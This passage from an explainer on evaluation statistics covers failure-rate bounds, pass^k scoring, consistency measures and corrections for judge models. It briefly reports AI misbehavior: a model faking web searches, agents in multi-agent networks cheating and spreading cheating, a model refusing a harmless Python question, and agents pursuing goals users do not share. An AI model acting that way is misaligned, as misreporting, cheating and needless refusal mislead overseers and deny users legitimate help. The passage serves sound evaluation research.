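The bound also depends on the samples being independent and drawn under the same conditions as real use. Three hundred runs at temperature 0 may be almost identical, so they show little about what happens at a higher temperature. And the bound applies only if someone has checked each answer against a reference.

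### How much do varied prompts help?

Testing many different prompts instead of repeating one helps a great deal if the prompts are a random sample of real use. Let $q_x$ be the failure rate on prompt $x$, and $\bar q$ its average over all real prompts. A single answer to a randomly drawn prompt fails with probability $\bar q$, so the formula above now bounds the failure rate over all use.

Suppose a model always fails on 1% of prompts and never fails on the rest. An evaluator who picks one prompt at random and repeats it 300 times has a 99% chance of seeing no failures. If the evaluator instead draws 300 prompts at random and samples each once, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 95%. A new prompt is therefore usually more useful than another sample of an old one for estimating the overall failure rate.

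Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations from an earlier model's deployment, removed the last reply and had a newer model write its own. GPT-5.2 classified only 5.12% of these simulated conversations as evaluations, about the same rate as for real ones, so the method largely avoided recognizable tests.

The simulations helped predict changes in misbehavior after release. Among types of disallowed content whose frequency changed by at least half, they got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for prompts chosen because they had caused problems before. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The largest error was in forecasting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and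 the actual rate was 35.2, mainly because the simulated environment did not match the real one.

Even varied prompts can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including it. Past conversations also can't represent uses that become possible only with a new model.

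Researchers can write prompts for situations that past use doesn't cover, but a handwritten set is not a random sample, so the bound no longer applies to real use. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios and still warns that "full coverage is impossible". It lists gaps including very long tasks, languages other than English, impossible tasks and work alongside other AI agents. Vaid's experiments combined the last two.

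Groups of agents add a further difficulty because the agents' behavior changes the situations they face. If each agent in a team of 16 independently has a 4% chance of cheating when it sees only honest work, the chance that at least one cheats in the first round is $1 - 0.96^{16}$, or 48%. If an automated check accepts that cheat, the other agents are no longer in the situation where the 4% was measured.

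In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one cheater and let each agent see the unlabeled code of six neighbors. Where honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents cheating on the first problem reached 30% after three more rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. All 3,055 agents given a second problem followed the rule. But a failure rate measured on agents working alone would have poorly predicted the group's behavior on the first problem.

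## How should consistency be reported so that it is informative?

A consistency score is informative when evaluators report it alongside a misbehavior rate, which they need an outside reference to measure. The score can then show whether failures are steady or occasional, and it can help people decide which answers to read.

### Start with a reference

Huynh (2026), in *Consistency Without Alignment*, built a task in which the reference could be calculated exactly. A model is given two lists of ten objects and a secret pair made up of one object from each list. It can send a partner one of six descriptions, such as "about the size of a football", to help the partner pick that pair out of the 100 possible pairs. Human ratings give the size of every object, so Huynh could calculate how much each description would narrow the search.

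The experiment tested seven open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, each under three rules for turning probabilities into a choice, for a total of 21 combinations. Each model saw every item twice, with the descriptions in a different order each time. Huynh counted how often the model chose the same description both times, then subtracted the rate expected from its general preference for certain descriptions alone. A model that picks one description 93% of the time, whatever the objects are, will choose the same description both times in about 87% of cases.

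All 21 combinations scored above zero on this test, so the choices depended on the objects. Huynh then rated the choices from 0 for the least useful description available to 1 for the most useful. Random choices averaged 0.459, and the 21 combinations averaged between 0.463 and 0.670. Eight were indistinguishable from random choice. Five of those eight also chose descriptions that fitted the secret pair worse than random ones would, although one was worse by only 0.01. Across the 21 combinations, the correlation between dependence on the objects and distance from random choice was 0.30.

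The first test could not have revealed this because it compares a model's choices with what the same model would do if it ignored the objects. It can rule out a fixed habit, but it can't show whether the model chose the right description. Suppose a model always described the first object in the first list instead of the secret pair. Its choices would change with the objects and stay the same when the descriptions were reshuffled, so it would pass, but its partner would learn nothing about the pair.

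The experiment was limited to small models and 125 items, and the small number of items partly explains the eight results. The main analysis used size because choices did not reliably depend on the objects for the other three properties tested. The experiment measured consistency across option orders, not across repeated samples. But the gap in the first test follows from logic and would remain with larger models.

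The reference can be a single answer or, when a spread of answers is right, a target distribution. On questions without an answer key, evaluators can at least use contradictions to report a minimum error rate.

### Require every attempt to succeed

A single score can reward being right and being stable together. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test of customer service agents, proposed counting a task as passed only if all $k$ attempts succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $\rho$, the chance of passing is

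$$\text{pass}^k = \rho^k$$

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 43% chance ($0.9^8$) of succeeding eight times in a row. The older measure, pass@k, requires only one success in $k$ attempts. That suits a programmer who can test several solutions and keep the one that works, but it is less suitable for an airline whose agent handles each refund once.

The table compares both with outcome consistency, a measure from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) that equals $(2\rho-1)^2$.

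| Success rate on a task | At least one of 8 succeeds | All 8 succeed | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0 |
| 90% | over 99.99% | 43% | 0.64 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

An agent that always fails gets the top score for outcome consistency. This is deliberate, because Rabanser and colleagues wanted to measure reliability separately from ability. They also keep safety violations out of their overall score, because an average can hide rare disasters. They warn that an agent can be consistent while pursuing goals its user does not share.

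Evaluators have to calculate the all-attempts score for each task and then average. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that raising the average success rate to the power $k$ generally gives a different number. With $k = 8$, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task scores 43%, while one that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth scores 90%. In Yao and colleagues' retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time and passed about 25% of tasks when all eight attempts had to succeed. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have passed only 2% of tasks on all eight attempts.

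The true success rate is unknown, so evaluators estimate the score from $c$ successes in $n$ runs:

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 18 successes in 20 runs and $k = 8$, this gives 35%. Raising the observed 90% to the eighth power gives 43%, but that method overestimates the true score on average.

### Easy questions, sixteen times in a row

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) extends this scoring to changes in the question. Its 544 questions involve tasks that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions form 136 groups, each with an original and three close variants. Eighteen models answered every question six times, and the strictest score estimates the chance that a model gets all four versions right four times each.

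The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, and each solved every group at least once in 16 attempts. When all 16 attempts had to be right, they averaged 86%.

Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strict score came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs. When those six wrong answers were the same, repeated sampling would have shown no disagreement. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 97.8% on one try and 97.5% when four tries at the same question all had to be right, so nearly all its remaining errors were on questions it got wrong almost every time. Requiring correct answers to all four versions of a question lowered its score much more, to 92.4%.

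Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one model had failed, so the scores don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. The 86% also has no human score to compare it with, because each person answered only the original questions, and only once.

The exam tests accuracy, but the same scoring works for a safety rule if "right" means "acceptable under the rule". The number of attempts should match how the model will be used, and should be large if an attacker can keep asking.

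### Use disagreement to decide what people read

Human review is slow, but software can measure disagreement quickly, which makes it useful for choosing what to review. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a panel of models searched for mistakes in a dataset that records which sense of a word each sentence uses. The researchers flagged the 363 items where the models most strongly disagreed with the existing label, and human reviewers corrected 211 of them. The paper warns against treating this as the dataset's error rate, since the panel had picked the most suspicious items. The corrections also favored senses that at least one model chose, because nobody reviewed the labels that the models agreed with.

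Disagreement can also expose faults in the reference that models are judged against. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve models on more than 300,000 scenarios in which two values conflict. Where the models disagreed most, violations of the developers' written specifications were 5 to 13 times as common. The study traced many of the disagreements to contradictory or vague rules in those specifications.

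Both studies used disagreement involving several models. Disagreement between one model's samples should be similarly useful, since van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that the verdicts which varied between repeats were also the most likely to change with the framing.

Agreement between models is a poor reason to skip human review. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) tested a rule that accepted a label when two models agreed and otherwise sent the case to a person. The rule sent 32% to 43% of cases to people, but for all five pairs of models, agreement that a case needed urgent review by a clinician was unreliable.

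*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studied errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples and in its top-scoring answer. Althoubi (2026) reports in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* that semantic entropy ranked these errors as more suspicious than correct answers only 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. It did so 88% of the time for errors that varied between samples.

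Althoubi also tested two Qwen3 models on five sets of questions, with reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For the smaller model on MATH-500, the probability rose from 38% to 51%. Reasoning also made errors rarer, but disagreement between samples is less likely to reveal the ones that remain.

People should therefore read a random sample of the unanimous answers too. Suppose a model gives mixed answers to 150 of 1,000 prompts and unanimous answers to the other 850. Reviewers check all 150 and find a violation in 60. They also check 85 randomly chosen unanimous prompts and find violations in 5, which suggests about 50 among all 850. The estimated total is 110 prompts with violations, and checking only the mixed answers would have missed nearly half of them. Because reviewers checked so few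 unanimous prompts, the true number with violations among the 850 could plausibly be from about 20 to 110.

*When Models Disagree* (2026), a study of public comments on policy, took a similar precaution. Its human annotator labeled 40 comments, ten from each of four groups, and one group was made up of comments on which the models agreed.

Dispersion is much less suitable for ranking or rewarding models. Ranking by dispersion would rate a model that refuses everything the same as one that is always right, and majority-vote training has already produced a model that answered 0 to every question.

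### A small evaluation report

Suppose an evaluator tests one model on four prompts. Each prompt has a plain version and one with an added detail about the user that should not change which answers are acceptable. The evaluator takes 20 samples of each version and calculates the two kinds of spread in nats, as in the earlier test for sycophancy.

| Prompt (added detail) | Wrong answers of 20, plain / with detail | Misbehavior rate | Right 4 times on both versions | Within-prompt spread | Between-framing spread |
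|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can I drive after four beers? (experienced driver) | 0 / 20 | 50% | 0% | 0 | 0.693 |
| How do I build a bomb? (chemistry teacher) | 1 / 1 | 5% | 64% | 0.199 | 0 |
| How do I kill a Python process? (beginner) | 20 / 20 | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Name a tree (keen gardener) | 0 / 0 | 0% | 100% | 0.693 | 0 |

On the driving question, the model gives in to the user's confidence, so the evaluator should try more framings. The bomb request produces occasional lapses, and 40 samples are too few to estimate their rate well. The model wrongly refuses the Python question every time, and only the comparison with a reference reveals the error. For the tree, it answers "oak" half the time and "willow" the other half, so its high spread needs no correction.

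Averaging each column would give a misbehavior rate of 39% and spreads of 0.22 and 0.17. A reader could not identify any of these problems from those averages, so the evaluator should publish the rows as well. The rates also depend on how common each version is in real use. If only one user in ten mentions being an experienced driver, the misbehavior rate on the first question is 10% instead of 50%.

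*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, has a table with separate columns for success on all three attempts, success on at least one, the gap between them, and the spread of scores. On one class of decisions, 11 of 13 agents never got all three attempts at a task right, and the paper reports that the failures recurred from one attempt to the next.

### Who sets the reference?

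A reference contains decisions that people can dispute. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that developers' specifications often contain contradictions and gaps, which leave considerable discretion to the people who rank a model's answers. Even an exam with clear answers involves such decisions. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures because the questions were harmless, and this lowered Claude Opus 5.5's strict score from 67.4% to 63.0%.

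Evaluators can publish the rule they applied, say who wrote it, and give results under each reasonable interpretation of it. When samples disagree, they should check whether the rule is clear before attributing the disagreement to the model.

### When the judge is wrong

Judge models add their own errors, which matter most when misbehavior is rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable answers. If a model's true misbehavior rate is 1%, the judge flags 5.85% of its answers, and most of those flags are false.

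*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction that uses a set of answers labeled by both people and the judge. Let $f$ be the share of answers flagged, $s$ the share of violations caught, and $a$ the share of acceptable answers wrongly flagged. The corrected misbehavior rate is

$$\hat q = \frac{f-a}{s-a} = \frac{0.0585-0.05}{0.90-0.05} = 0.01$$

The judge's error rates may differ between models, for example if it mistakes one model's blunt style for a violation. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that applying the same correction to several models can then bias the comparison and even reverse it.

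All-attempts scoring magnifies the effect of these mistakes. If a judge independently rejects 1% of correct answers, a perfect model has only an 85% chance of passing all 16 attempts, about the same as the top five models' average on Humanity's First Exam. Kelly and colleagues had a second model audit the failures, and it classified only about 0.3% of all answers as wrongly or debatably rejected. Errors at that rate would lower a perfect model's score by about 5 points if they were independent, and by less if they were concentrated on a few questions.

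### How many samples are worth paying for?

Humanity's First Exam needed 58,752 answers for 18 models, and long agent tasks cost far more per attempt. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) says that too many published results rest on a single run and too few papers state how many runs they used.

New prompts are usually worth more than repeats for estimating average success, just as they are for finding rare failures. If an evaluator samples each of $M$ randomly chosen prompts $N$ times, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the average success rate as

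$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]}{NM}$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true success rates across prompts. Extra runs shrink only the second term. The table shows three ways to allocate 400 answers, assuming success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Prompts | Samples per prompt | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 6.8 points |
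| 100 | 4 | 3.5 points |
| 400 | 1 | 2.5 points |

An evaluator who ran 20 prompts 20 times each and treated the 400 answers as independent would report an error of about 2.5 points, which is far too small. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend fitting an explicit statistical model, which can separate the sources of variation and estimate how hard each question is. Their report for the US standards agency NIST demonstrates the method on 22 models and three benchmarks.

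One sample per prompt gives the most precise average but doesn't show how much the answers to a prompt vary. A reasonable compromise is to sample many prompts a few times each, then take more samples where the answers disagree or where a single failure would be serious. The evaluator should report those extra samples separately, because including them in the average would give too much weight to the prompts that looked worst.
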